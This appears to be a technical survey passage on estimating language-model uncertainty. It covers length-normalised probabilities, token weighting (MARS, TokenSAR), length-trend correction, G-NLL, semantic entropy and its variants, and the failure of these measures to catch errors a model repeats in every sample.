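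On French–English translation, the sum tended to defer the longest outputs, and the mean tended to defer the shortest. The small model's average token probability rose with position, because the early words of a sentence narrow down the later ones. This probably explains why the mean tended to defer short outputs. Suppose the first five tokens of every translation have a probability of 0.70 and the rest have 0.95. A 5-token translation then has a length-normalised probability of 0.70, while a 20-token translation has 0.88. The longer translation gets the higher score even though both have the same probabilities at the positions they share.

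Some preference for deferring long outputs was justified, because the small model's longest translations often repeated a phrase over and over, and quality scores fell somewhat with length. An oracle that deferred the translations the larger model would improve most also favoured long outputs, but less strongly than the sum did. A good score for this task should therefore depend on length, but less than the sum does.

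Gupta and colleagues then tried quantiles of the token probabilities. The 0-quantile, or minimum, picked out repetitions and unknown characters, which tend to have very low probabilities. The 0.8-quantile deferred short outputs, where even the easier tokens were uncertain. The table shows how much several scores improved the cascade over random deferral, as the percentage change in the area under the curve of quality against deferral rate.

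| Task | Sum | Mean | Minimum | 0.8-quantile | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| French–English translation | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | +2.2 | +3.0 |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.7 | +5.2 |

No single quantile works well on every task. The 0.8-quantile is the best fixed score for MNLI and the worst for Swahili questions. The learned rule in the last column feeds a set of quantiles, along with the sum and the mean, into a small neural network. Quantiles are convenient because they give the same number of features for an answer of any length. Padding the list of token probabilities with zeros to a fixed length also does this, but it performed poorly in many cases.

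The learned rule was the most consistent across 17 datasets, though the plain sum beat it on the Swahili questions. Adding internal activations from both models improved results further on several tasks, including TriviaQA, where the gain rose to 19.6%.

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the network learned to predict whether the large model would be right where the small one was wrong, so these results don't directly measure confidence. The target is the same when both models are wrong as when both are right, because deferring gains nothing in either case. A low output therefore doesn't mean that the small model's answer is correct. To estimate confidence from the same features, one would have to train the network to predict whether that answer is correct.

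### Giving more weight to the words that answer the question

Quantiles can find a doubtful token but can't tell whether it matters. In "The capital of France is Paris.", the least probable token was "The", at 0.30, and the answer is right whatever word comes first. Bakman, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *MARS*, weight each token by how much it contributes to answering the question. The name stands for Meaning-Aware Response Scoring. Their score is

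MARS = Π p_l^(w_l), with w_l = 1/(2L) + u_l/2

where u_l is the importance of token l and the importances sum to 1. Half of the total weight is spread evenly, as in the length-normalised probability, and the other half goes to the important tokens. They compute the importances in four steps:

1. Split the answer into phrases, so that "William" and "Shakespeare" stay together.
2. Remove one phrase at a time. A separate model, built to judge answers to questions, compares the shortened answer with the full one and returns a number o between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if the shortened answer is still just as good.
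3. Take 1 − o as the raw importance of the phrase, and apply a softmax with a temperature of 0.01 so that the importances sum to 1.
4. Divide each phrase's importance equally among its tokens.

The temperature in step 3 is so low that a phrase whose raw importance is 0.1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight (e^10). As a result, one phrase usually gets nearly all the weight.

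Without "Paris", the sentence about France no longer gives the answer, so "Paris" should get almost all the importance. Its probability is 0.97, and the length-normalised probability of the sentence is 0.82. If "Paris" gets all the importance, MARS is the geometric mean of the two, √(0.82 × 0.97) = 0.89. In the dilution example, if the doubtful token at 0.3 is the one that matters, MARS gives 0.48 for the 5-token answer and 0.54 for the 50-token answer. The score still rises with length, but much less than the length-normalised probability, which rises from 0.78 to 0.97.

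Running the judging model once per phrase would be slow, so Bakman and colleagues trained a network with 110 million parameters to find the phrases and score their importance in one pass. It adds about 1.5% to the computing and memory needs of a 7-billion-parameter model.

The MARS paper tested five open models on three sets of factual questions, with GPT-3.5 judging the answers. Replacing the length-normalised probability with MARS raised the AUROC in all 15 combinations, by 0.004 to 0.058, with an average gain of 0.028. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B rose from 0.702 to 0.751. Semantic entropy, which requires several sampled answers, reached 0.811 in the same test, so weighting the tokens of one answer recovers only part of the improvement that sampling can give.

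A further test suggests that some tokens are uninformative even inside the important phrase. Bakman and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a model that writes "Shakespeare" as two tokens, "Shake" and "speare". The model could be uncertain about the first, but the second would be almost certain to follow. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, giving a phrase's whole importance to its least certain token worked as well as dividing it equally among the tokens, with an AUROC of 0.751 either way. Giving it all to the most certain token reduced the AUROC to 0.699, slightly below the result without MARS.

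The gain nearly disappeared on 415 medical questions, where the AUROC rose only from 0.624 to 0.629. Bakman and colleagues suggest this is because medical answers need several sentences of explanation, while trivia answers are short. The very low softmax temperature may also contribute, because an explanation can contain several phrases that all have to be right, and the method gives nearly all the importance to one.

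TokenSAR, which Jinhao Duan and colleagues proposed in *Shifting Attention to Relevance* (2023), is a similar weighted mean without the evenly spread half. It measures uncertainty, so higher values are worse:

TokenSAR = −Σ r̃_l ln p_l, with r̃_l = r_l / Σ_j r_j

The relevance r_l is 1 minus the similarity in meaning between the answer with token l and the answer without it. If "Paris" had all the relevance, TokenSAR would be −ln 0.97 = 0.03, a confidence of 0.97. The two methods differ mainly in how much they concentrate the weight on a few tokens. TokenSAR divides each relevance by the total, so in a long answer many slightly relevant tokens can add up to a large share of the weight. Both methods need an additional model to assess meaning, and if that model gives the important word too little weight, the score can be worse than a plain average.

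### Subtracting the trend in length

A different approach leaves the token weights alone and corrects the finished score. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, estimate how a score usually changes with length and then subtract that trend. The method works with any uncertainty score u, including the negative of the sum or mean of logs:

1. Collect a set of model outputs y, with their lengths |y| and uncertainty scores u(y).
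2. Fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length, û(y) = α|y| + β. This needs no correct answers.
3. For a new output, keep the residual, u(y) − û(y). A positive residual means the output is more uncertain than is usual for its length.
4. If quality really does change with length on the task, fit a second line to labelled examples, q̂(y) = δ|y| + γ, and subtract its prediction as well.

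The last step restores the part of the trend that reflects differences in quality. If longer answers are worse, q̂ is lower for them, so subtracting it gives them a higher uncertainty.

Suppose uncertainty, measured as the negative sum of logs, typically follows the line û = 0.2|y| + 1. A 10-token answer scores 4 and a 50-token answer scores 9. The line predicts 3 and 11, so the residuals are +1 and −2, which makes the short answer the more uncertain one. If accuracy also falls with length, following q̂ = 0.9 − 0.01|y|, step 4 subtracts 0.8 from the short answer's residual and 0.4 from the long answer's. This leaves 0.2 and −2.4, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 2.6. The change is small because accuracy ranges from 0 to 1 while the residuals span several units. The formula doesn't rescale them to match, so the effect of the quality trend depends on the units of the uncertainty score.

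Vashurin and colleagues tested the method on translation, one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSum) and GSM8K maths problems. They used base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, plus EuroLLM 9B for translation only. The table gives the slopes of the lines they fitted, with lengths normalised. A positive slope for an uncertainty score means longer outputs tend to get higher scores. The translation row shows the range over eight datasets and three models, and the other rows give Llama's slope first and Gemma's second.

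| Task | Quality | Negative sum of logs | Negative mean of logs | Mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −0.18 to 0.17 | 0.20 to 0.63 | −0.18 to 0.00 | −0.24 to −0.06 |
| Summaries | 0.06, 0.13 | 0.14, 0.05 | −0.26, −0.30 | −0.28, −0.32 |
| Maths | −0.28, −0.19 | 0.42, 0.32 | −0.11, −0.10 | −0.10, −0.09 |

The slopes confirm, in newer models and on more tasks, the over-correction that Gupta and colleagues described. Uncertainty rises with length under the sum and falls with length under both averages. The problem is clearest in maths, where longer solutions were less accurate but both averages gave them lower uncertainty. The sum correctly gave them higher uncertainty. Longer summaries were slightly better, so there the sum had the wrong direction, while the averages had the right direction but exaggerated the effect.

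For translation, Vashurin and colleagues skip step 4 because, they say, quality hardly depends on length. They report that most of the quality slopes are not statistically significant, but 45 of the 72 slopes in their detailed results have p-values below 0.05. Most of the slopes are small compared with those for the sum, but some are as large as those for the mean. With Llama on one German–English dataset, for example, the slope was −0.18 for COMET, a neural model that grades translations, and −0.05 for the negative mean of logs, so longer translations were worse but looked more certain. Removing the entire length trend stops longer translations from looking more certain, but it also discards the information that they deserve less trust.

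The correction still improved the ranking of translations. The next table shows the average change in PRR. The three translation columns use the same outputs but different models to grade them.

| Uncertainty score | Translation, COMET | Translation, XComet | Translation, MetricX | Summaries | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sum of logs | +0.09 | +0.09 | +0.18 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Negative mean of logs | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
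| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.07 | +0.03 | +0.01 | +0.08 |

The slopes explain the pattern in the maths column. The averages gained the most because their trends ran opposite to the trend in accuracy, while the sum gained nothing because it already penalised long solutions. The largest single improvements were for the sum on Finnish–English translation. With Llama and COMET, its PRR rose from 0.19 to 0.47, while the mean's stayed at 0.52. The correction there mainly repaired a score that had been worse than the mean.

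The gain from length correction is smaller than average for someone who already uses the best uncorrected score. On maths, correction raised the best PRR from 0.36 to 0.40 for Llama and from 0.39 to 0.40 for Gemma. However, the best uncorrected scores required sampling several answers, while corrected mean token entropy needs only one. On translation graded with COMET, corrected mean token entropy was the best score in most cases. Malinin and Gales instead found entropy much weaker than the mean of logs, but they used older translation models and graded translations by word overlap with a reference.

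The method assumes that both trends are straight lines. Vashurin and colleagues tried curves on Llama's translations and found that a cubic did about as well as a line, while a quadratic was often worse for the averages. They warn that a line may not be enough for dialogue or multi-step reasoning. The method also requires knowing in advance whether quality depends on length. Each fitted line applies only to one model, task and score, and if users start asking for longer answers, the old line may subtract too much or too little.

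### The case for leaving the sum alone

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* and length normalisation both treat the sum of logs as a flawed score that needs correcting. *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* (2024) argues that the sum is the principled measure, provided that one computes it for the right output. Its measure, G-NLL, is

−ln P(ŷ | x), where ŷ is the model's most probable output for the prompt x

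Finding ŷ exactly would mean searching an enormous number of possible outputs. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, approximates ŷ with much less computation. The argument depends on this choice of output, because the probability of an arbitrary sampled answer is a much weaker indicator of the model's uncertainty.

The paper derives the measure from proper scoring rules, the theory behind the proper losses used in training. For example, suppose a scoring rule gives a predicted output a penalty of 1 if a different output occurs and 0 if it matches. If outputs occur with the model's own probabilities, the best prediction is ŷ, and its average penalty is 1 − P(ŷ | x). No prediction has a lower average penalty, so this value measures how unpredictable the model's output is. It ranks questions in the same order as G-NLL and requires neither sampling nor division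 by length.

Length-normalised scores don't form a probability distribution, as Bakman and colleagues acknowledge. For the three answers about France, the length-normalised probabilities were 0.50, 0.50 and 0.82, which add up to 1.82. Only one of these answers can occur at a time, so their actual probabilities can't add up to more than 1. Some methods nevertheless add up the length-normalised scores of answers with the same meaning, as if they were probabilities.

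The main objection to G-NLL is that P(ŷ | x) is the probability of one exact wording. This may not matter much for one-word answers, because a single wording often has most of the probability. But a paragraph can have so many acceptable wordings that even the most probable one has a negligible probability. G-NLL then mostly measures how many ways there are to say something, which grows with length whether or not the content is right. The theory justifies the sum as a measure of uncertainty about the output text, which can differ widely from uncertainty about the answer.

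*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Natural Language Generation* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 measures on question answering. It averaged results over several language models that judged whether answers were correct. Lukas Aichberger worked on both this comparison and G-NLL. G-NLL was among the top three measures in 38% of cases, against 13% for the mean of logs, 13% for the lowest token probability and 6% for TokenSAR. But counting the tokens in the answer, without using probabilities, made the top three in 31% of cases. The reference answers were mostly one or two words long, so a long answer may have meant the model didn't know, or the judges may have favoured short answers. Either way, some of G-NLL's success on such questions could come from its dependence on length.

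Gupta and colleagues' results also give some support to the sum, which beat the mean on 9 of their 17 datasets, lost on 4 and tied on 4. Many of these datasets have short answers or fixed labels, so the answer is close to a single decision and the objection about wordings is weak.

For translation, whether the mean or the sum performs better depends on the metric used to grade the translations. In the uncorrected results of Vashurin and colleagues, the mean had a higher PRR than the sum in all 24 combinations of model and dataset when MetricX was the grader. With COMET, the mean had a higher PRR in 14 combinations and the sum in 9, with one tie. Both comparisons used the same translations and confidence scores.

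On maths problems, where longer solutions were less accurate, the sum had a higher PRR than the mean for both models (0.32 against 0.30 for one, and 0.30 against 0.25 for the other). After the correction replaced the mean's length trend with the trend in accuracy, the mean's PRRs rose to 0.38 and 0.36, higher than the sum's. The sum had done better because it penalised length, and a fitted line could apply that penalty more accurately.

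## Measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings

Even after reweighting tokens or correcting for length, a confidence score still applies to a single wording. It can be low just because the model has divided its probability among several wordings of the same answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed adding up the probabilities of outputs with the same meaning, then measuring how spread out the probability is across meanings. They call this measure semantic entropy.

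Their example compares two models that have to name the capital of France:

| Probability | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| 0.1 | London | London |
| **Entropy over wordings** | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| **Entropy over meanings** | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The entropy over wordings is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.94 for both models. But the first model gives Rome almost as much probability as Paris, while the second gives Paris 0.9 across two wordings. Merging those wordings reduces the second model's entropy to −(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33.

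### The algorithm

Real models have far too many possible outputs to list, so Kuhn and colleagues estimate semantic entropy from a sample:

1. Sample several answers to the question, usually ten.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every cluster found so far. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, tests the pair in both directions. If each answer implies the other, the new answer joins the cluster. If it matches no cluster, it starts its own.
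3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster c to get P(c | x).
4. Compute the entropy, −Σ_c P(c | x) ln P(c | x).

The test in step 2 has to run in both directions because a detailed answer implies a vaguer one, but not vice versa. Each answer also has to be paired with the question, since "Paris" alone doesn't imply "The capital of France is Paris." Kuhn and colleagues checked the clustering against 300 hand-labelled outputs and found it correct in 92.7% of cases on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

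Semantic confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues tested for calibration, is the share of the largest class in the same distribution. Entropy also depends on how the remaining share is split among the other classes. If the largest class has a share of 0.6, the entropy is 0.67 when one other class has the rest and 1.23 when four others have 0.1 each. Entropy isn't a probability of being right, so most studies evaluate it by AUROC.

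### Using probabilities or only counts

Some commercial services return text without token probabilities. For these, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) uses a discrete version of the measure that replaces P(c | x) with the fraction of samples in each cluster.

The two versions can differ a lot in small samples. If the second model above produces "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" once each, counting gives shares of 2/3 and 1/3, with an entropy of 0.64. The probability version gives shares of 0.9 and 0.1, with the correct entropy of 0.33. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions detected errors about equally well with ten samples per question. Their probability version uses length-normalised probabilities, rescaled so that the cluster probabilities add up to 1.

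The estimator in the 2023 paper averaged −ln P(c | x) over the clusters, giving each the same weight. In the example, this is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.1) / 2 = 1.20, far above the true value, because London counts as much as Paris. Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models*, point out that such an average would require drawing meanings directly from their distribution, whereas a language model only produces wordings. They found that weighting each cluster by its probability, as the *Nature* paper also does, worked better in practice.

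### Results on question answering

Kuhn and colleagues tested four base models from Meta's OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets. They counted an answer as right if it overlapped enough with the reference answer. The results below are for the 30-billion-parameter model.

| | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.3% | 50.6% |
| Average number of clusters, right answers | 1.27 | 1.89 |
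| Average number of clusters, wrong answers | 1.77 | 3.89 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| AUROC, number of clusters | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy beat ordinary entropy, with or without length normalisation, and its lead over the length-normalised version grew with the number of samples. On TriviaQA, however, counting the distinct answers worked almost as well.

Farquhar and colleagues moved to instruction-tuned models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and to answers a sentence long. They used five datasets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, web searches and arithmetic, with 400 test questions from each. GPT-3.5 clustered the ten sampled answers, and GPT-4 judged whether a separate low-temperature answer was right. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROCs were:

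- 0.790 for semantic entropy
- 0.698 for P(True), which shows the model its own sampled answers and takes the probability it gives to the proposed answer being true
- 0.691 for entropy over wordings
- 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal activations

The trained classifier did even worse when its training questions came from a different dataset, whereas semantic entropy needs no training. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it might lag less in more capable models.

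*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024), from an overlapping group, tested several of the same models on the same five sources of questions and found a much smaller advantage for semantic entropy. For LLaMA 2 70B Chat, the average AUROC was 0.70 for semantic entropy and 0.77 for P(True). For Falcon 40B Instruct, the averages were 0.75 and 0.74. Nikitin and colleagues clustered answers with DeBERTa instead of the much larger GPT-3.5, and used Llama 3 8B instead of GPT-4 as the judge. Either change could explain part of the difference, so semantic entropy's lead in the *Nature* paper may depend on good clustering.

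Later comparisons are also mixed. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that length-normalised semantic entropy ranked in the top three of 14 measures in 56% of cases, more often than any other measure. SentenceSAR, which adjusts the probability of each sampled answer by its similarity to the others, did so in 44% of cases, P(True) in 25%, and semantic entropy without length normalisation in only 13%.

Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (*Beyond Semantic Entropy*, 2025) found that their own measure, SNNE, consistently beat semantic entropy on two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3-mini. But SNNE ranked only sixth of ten methods when McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, 2025) tested five models, including Gemma 3 12B. In that study, two estimates of how many different meanings a model could produce ranked above all but one of the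 other methods that need only text. The models in both studies have at most 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about much larger models.

### Clustering mistakes and graded similarity

Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which the clustering was too strict. They asked LLaMA 2 70B Chat when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Two of the sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998. The algorithm put the full date and the year in separate clusters, which raised the entropy enough to flag a correct answer as a likely error. The discrete entropy of those three answers alone is 0.64, although none of them contradicts another.

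A looser test can merge such answers. For short answers about individual facts in a biography, Farquhar and colleagues treated two answers as matching if at least one implied the other and neither contradicted the other. But this rule can make the clusters depend on the order of the answers. For example, "1998" matches both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other, so all three can end up in one cluster if "1998" comes first.

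Kernel language entropy, the method that Nikitin and colleagues introduced, avoids the yes-or-no decision. It works as follows:

1. Score each pair of answers in both directions, with 1 for implication, 0.5 for a neutral result and 0 for a contradiction, and add the two scores.
2. Treat the answers as points in a network whose connections have these weights. A function called a heat kernel turns the network into a table of similarities, in which two answers can be similar because both are connected to a third.
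3. Scale the table, K, so that its diagonal adds up to 1.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ of K, which also add up to 1, and compute the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ ln λ.

For two answers with similarity s, K has 1/2 on the diagonal and s/2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is 0.69 when s = 0, as for two separate clusters, and zero when s = 1, as for a single cluster. If the date and the year have a similarity of 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is 0.33. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable choice of K reproduces semantic entropy exactly, so hard clusters are a special case of their method.

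Kernel language entropy outperformed semantic entropy and the other baselines in most of the 60 combinations of 12 models and five datasets. Its average AUROC was 0.79 for both LLaMA 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct. It doesn't require token probabilities. One risk of graded similarity is that two answers can be close in meaning when only one is right. Giving contradictions a weight of zero helps, but only if the entailment model detects them. Measures based on embeddings, which represent each answer as a point in space, don't explicitly check for contradictions.

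### Meanings that the samples miss

Ten samples can miss an answer altogether. If the model gives an answer a probability of 5%, the chance that none of the ten samples contains it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The discrete version then assigns that answer zero probability. Such omissions make it underestimate entropy on average.

McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey missed. The clue is the number of species that appear exactly once. If f₁ of n sampled answers are the only members of their clusters, the estimated coverage of the sample is

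C = 1 − f₁/n

Suppose ten answers form clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1. Two of them are alone, so C = 0.8, which implies five meanings in total instead of the four observed. The Chao–Shen estimator multiplies each observed share by C and gives more weight to clusters that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

H = −Σ_c C p_c ln(C p_c) / [1 − (1 − C p_c)ⁿ]

For these clusters, it raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42. McCabe and colleagues' own hybrid estimator adds a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on graded similarity between answers, and uses the larger of the two. If every sampled answer is alone in its cluster, the first estimate is undefined and the hybrid uses only the second.

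The estimators were tested by comparing their entropy from ten samples with the probability version computed from 100 samples, which was treated as the true value. The table shows the mean squared error, first for Llama-3.1-8B and then for Gemma 3 12B.

| Questions | Plain counts | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.68, 0.09 | 0.56, 0.08 | 0.45, 0.06 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.78, 0.18 | 0.60, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.12 |
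| BioASQ | 1.68, 1.79 | 1.06, 1.10 | 0.80, 0.69 |

The hybrid was the most accurate in every case shown, but large errors remained on BioASQ, whose biomedical questions can have up to 15 reference answers. No correction can remove the problem entirely, because unbiased estimators of discrete entropy do not exist in general, as *SENECA* (2026) notes. That paper proposes another estimator for small samples.

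Aichberger and colleagues change the sampling instead. Their method, SDLG (semantically diverse language generation), starts from one answer and looks for a single token whose replacement would change the meaning. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" would be useless, while replacing "Einstein" would change the claim. SDLG combines three scores:

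- **Attribution** measures how much each token matters to the meaning. The entailment model compares the answer with itself, and the method calculates which tokens would have to change most for the result to become a contradiction.
- **Substitution** measures how closely a proposed replacement moves the answer in that direction.
- **Importance** is the probability that the language model gives to the replacement at that point.

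After a replacement, the language model completes the rest of the answer. This procedure produces rival answers far more often than ordinary sampling does, so each answer y is weighted by p(y)/q(y), where p is its probability under the model and q its probability under the new procedure. If a rival that ordinary sampling missed has p = 0.05 and q = 0.5, and it appears in five of ten new samples, each copy has a weight of 0.1. Its estimated share is then 5 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.05, which matches its probability under the model.

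Aichberger and colleagues report that SDLG outperformed earlier methods on several question sets while using the least computation. But it needs token probabilities, so it doesn't work with services that return only text.

Most of the computation in ordinary semantic entropy goes into generating the extra answers. Clustering ten answers takes at most 45 comparisons, or 90 runs of the entailment model, and fewer when many answers share a meaning. Kuhn and colleagues consider this small by comparison. The time still adds up in research. Clustering the answers for *SENECA* took about three days on one ordinary processor.

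### Long answers that never match

Two long answers can agree on the main point and still fail the two-way test because they differ in a detail. If two answers have a 90% chance of agreeing on each detail, independently of the others, they agree on everything 90% of the time with one detail, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Longer answers therefore tend to form more clusters, so the uncertainty estimate is still biased by length.

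Nguyen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between the average length of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to a SQuAD question and the number of clusters. Some of this may reflect real uncertainty, since a hard question can lead to answers that are both longer and more varied. The model's answers averaged only 4.1 words across the five question sets, so the problem can occur even when answers are short.

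In the extreme case, every answer is its own cluster. Discrete semantic entropy for ten samples then equals its maximum, ln 10 = 2.30, whatever the answers contain. The probability-based version becomes ordinary entropy over wordings, the measure it was meant to replace.

SNNE, or semantic nearest neighbour entropy, replaces the clusters with a similarity f between every pair of the n answers:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_j exp(f(a_i, a_j) / τ)

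The constant τ controls how heavily SNNE weights the most similar answers. Suppose no two of ten answers pass the two-way test, τ is 1, and each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself. If the similarity between different answers is 0.9, SNNE is −3.21. If it is 0.1, SNNE is −2.54, which indicates more uncertainty. Discrete semantic entropy is 2.30 in both cases.

With Phi-3-mini, SNNE also ranked outputs better by PRR than semantic entropy did on two summarisation and two translation datasets. The second-best text-only method was a simple measure of word overlap, which had done poorly on question answering. Nguyen and colleagues tested only single sentences. For paragraphs, Farquhar and colleagues split the text into factual claims, then sample answers about each one.

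### Scores from the shape of the distribution

Comparing meanings requires an entailment model or some other measure of similarity. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, use only the probabilities of many outputs. Their idea is that a confident model may divide its probability among several good outputs but should give very little to the rest. They find up to 100 likely outputs with beam search, which extends the most probable partial outputs at each step, and compute two scores from their sequence probabilities p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_N:

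- Ratio = p₁ / p_k
- Tail thinness = Σ_i p_i², after rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1

The ratio compares the best output with the k-th best, where k is tuned on separate examples. If 100 outputs are equally likely, tail thinness is 0.01. If three outputs share all the probability equally, it is 0.33, so a model with three good wordings still looks much more confident than one with no preference among 100.

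Flores and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, BART and Flan-T5, on nine datasets and measured the rank correlation between each score and output quality. One of their two scores did best on six datasets with BART and four with Flan-T5. On Russian–English translation with BART, tail thinness had a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.60 for the best earlier method. On news summaries from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, its correlation was only 0.10, compared with 0.30. They suggest that summaries have so many good wordings that 100 outputs may be too few.

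The comparison did not include semantic entropy, so these results don't show whether the scores can replace it. Flores and colleagues also use "calibration" to mean correlation with quality, which is closer to discrimination. They report correlations without their signs, so a score that correlated with quality in the wrong direction would look useful.

A more basic limit is that tail thinness measures only the shape of a distribution, not what the outputs mean. It is 0.42 for both of the models that named the capital of France, although one divides its probability between Paris and Rome and the other between two wordings of Paris. Flores and colleagues found that tail thinness performed much like entropy over whole outputs, which has the same limit.

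### Errors repeated in every sample

All these methods measure disagreement between sampled answers, so they miss an error that the model repeats every time, such as a misconception learned from the training data. The entropy in that case is zero. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with the random seed. For example, a model might name the correct target of the cancer drug sotorasib in one sample and a different mutation of the same protein in the next.

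*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. An error can meet this definition even if the model sometimes gives a different answer. For example, if a wrong answer has a probability of 0.95, all 15 samples will give it 46% of the time.

Such errors can be common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, when all samples had the same meaning, the answer was wrong nearly half the time. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. With a Mistral model, semantic entropy missed more of these errors at a sampling temperature of 0.5 than at 1, which is expected because samples vary less at lower temperatures.

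The effect is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) sampled five answers per question and found that semantic entropy averaged 0.06 for right answers and 0.12 for wrong ones, out of a maximum of ln 5 = 1.61. Its AUROC was 0.58, barely better than chance. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same task. Farquhar and colleagues had found that semantic entropy did better than a trained classifier, but on questions where arbitrary errors were probably more common. They also warn that such classifiers do worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

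Aichberger and colleagues' theory explains why more samples from the same model don't help. They divide the total uncertainty about an answer into two parts:

total uncertainty = entropy of this model's answers + average divergence from other plausible models

Other plausible models would fit the training data about as well but might answer differently. Semantic entropy measures only the part of the uncertainty that comes from variation in this model's own answers. If the model always gives the same answer, that part is zero, however much the other models' answers would differ.

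*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) pools answers from several models before computing semantic entropy. If one model always answers A and another always answers B, each has a semantic entropy of zero, but the entropy of their pooled answers is 0.69. Pooling can expose an error that only one model makes, but it fails if all the models learned the same error, which is plausible when their training data overlap.

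## How length and temperature change the confidence assigned to a meaning

After answers are grouped by meaning, each answer still needs a weight. Many implementations of semantic entropy use length-normalised probabilities as the weights, which reintroduces length bias. The sampling temperature also affects the confidence assigned to a meaning, because it changes which answers appear in the sample.

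### Length bias inside a group of answers

Suppose a model samples four different answers to the question about France's capital, once each. The probabilities are invented.

| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Length-normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| It's Paris | 3 | 0.15 | 0.53 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | 7 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The three Paris answers have a total probability of 0.65, and all four answers together have 0.85, so the semantic confidence in Paris is 0.65 / 0.85 = 0.76. With length-normalised probabilities, it is 1.65 / 1.85 = 0.89. The model's true probability of a Paris answer can't be that high, because Lyon alone has 0.20, which leaves at most 0.80 for Paris.

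If the model instead names Lyon in a seven-token sentence with a probability of 0.05, the raw confidence in Paris rises to 0.65 / 0.70 = 0.93 because Lyon is now less likely. But the length-normalised probability of the Lyon sentence is 0.65, so the length-normalised confidence in Paris falls to 0.72. Length normalisation shifts confidence towards the meaning that the model expresses in longer sentences.

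Length normalisation can give rare wordings a large effect on the confidence assigned to a meaning. A 20-token paraphrase with a probability of 0.001 has a length-normalised probability of 0.71, so it adds more to its group than the one-word answer "Paris", which has a probability of 0.40.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret length normalisation as assuming that an answer's expected uncertainty doesn't depend on its length. They found that normalising made a large difference on CoQA, whose reference answers vary in length, but none on TriviaQA, where nearly all reference answers are very short.

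### What counting avoids

Counting the sampled answers in each group avoids this problem. A model produces each answer in proportion to its probability, so a group's expected share of the samples equals its total probability, however long its answers are. The tests in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* used this method.

Counts are noisy in small samples. With ten samples and a true share of 0.76, the standard error is 0.14. Counts also depend on the clustering, which tends to split long answers that differ in a detail, and on the temperature, which changes the distribution the samples are drawn from.

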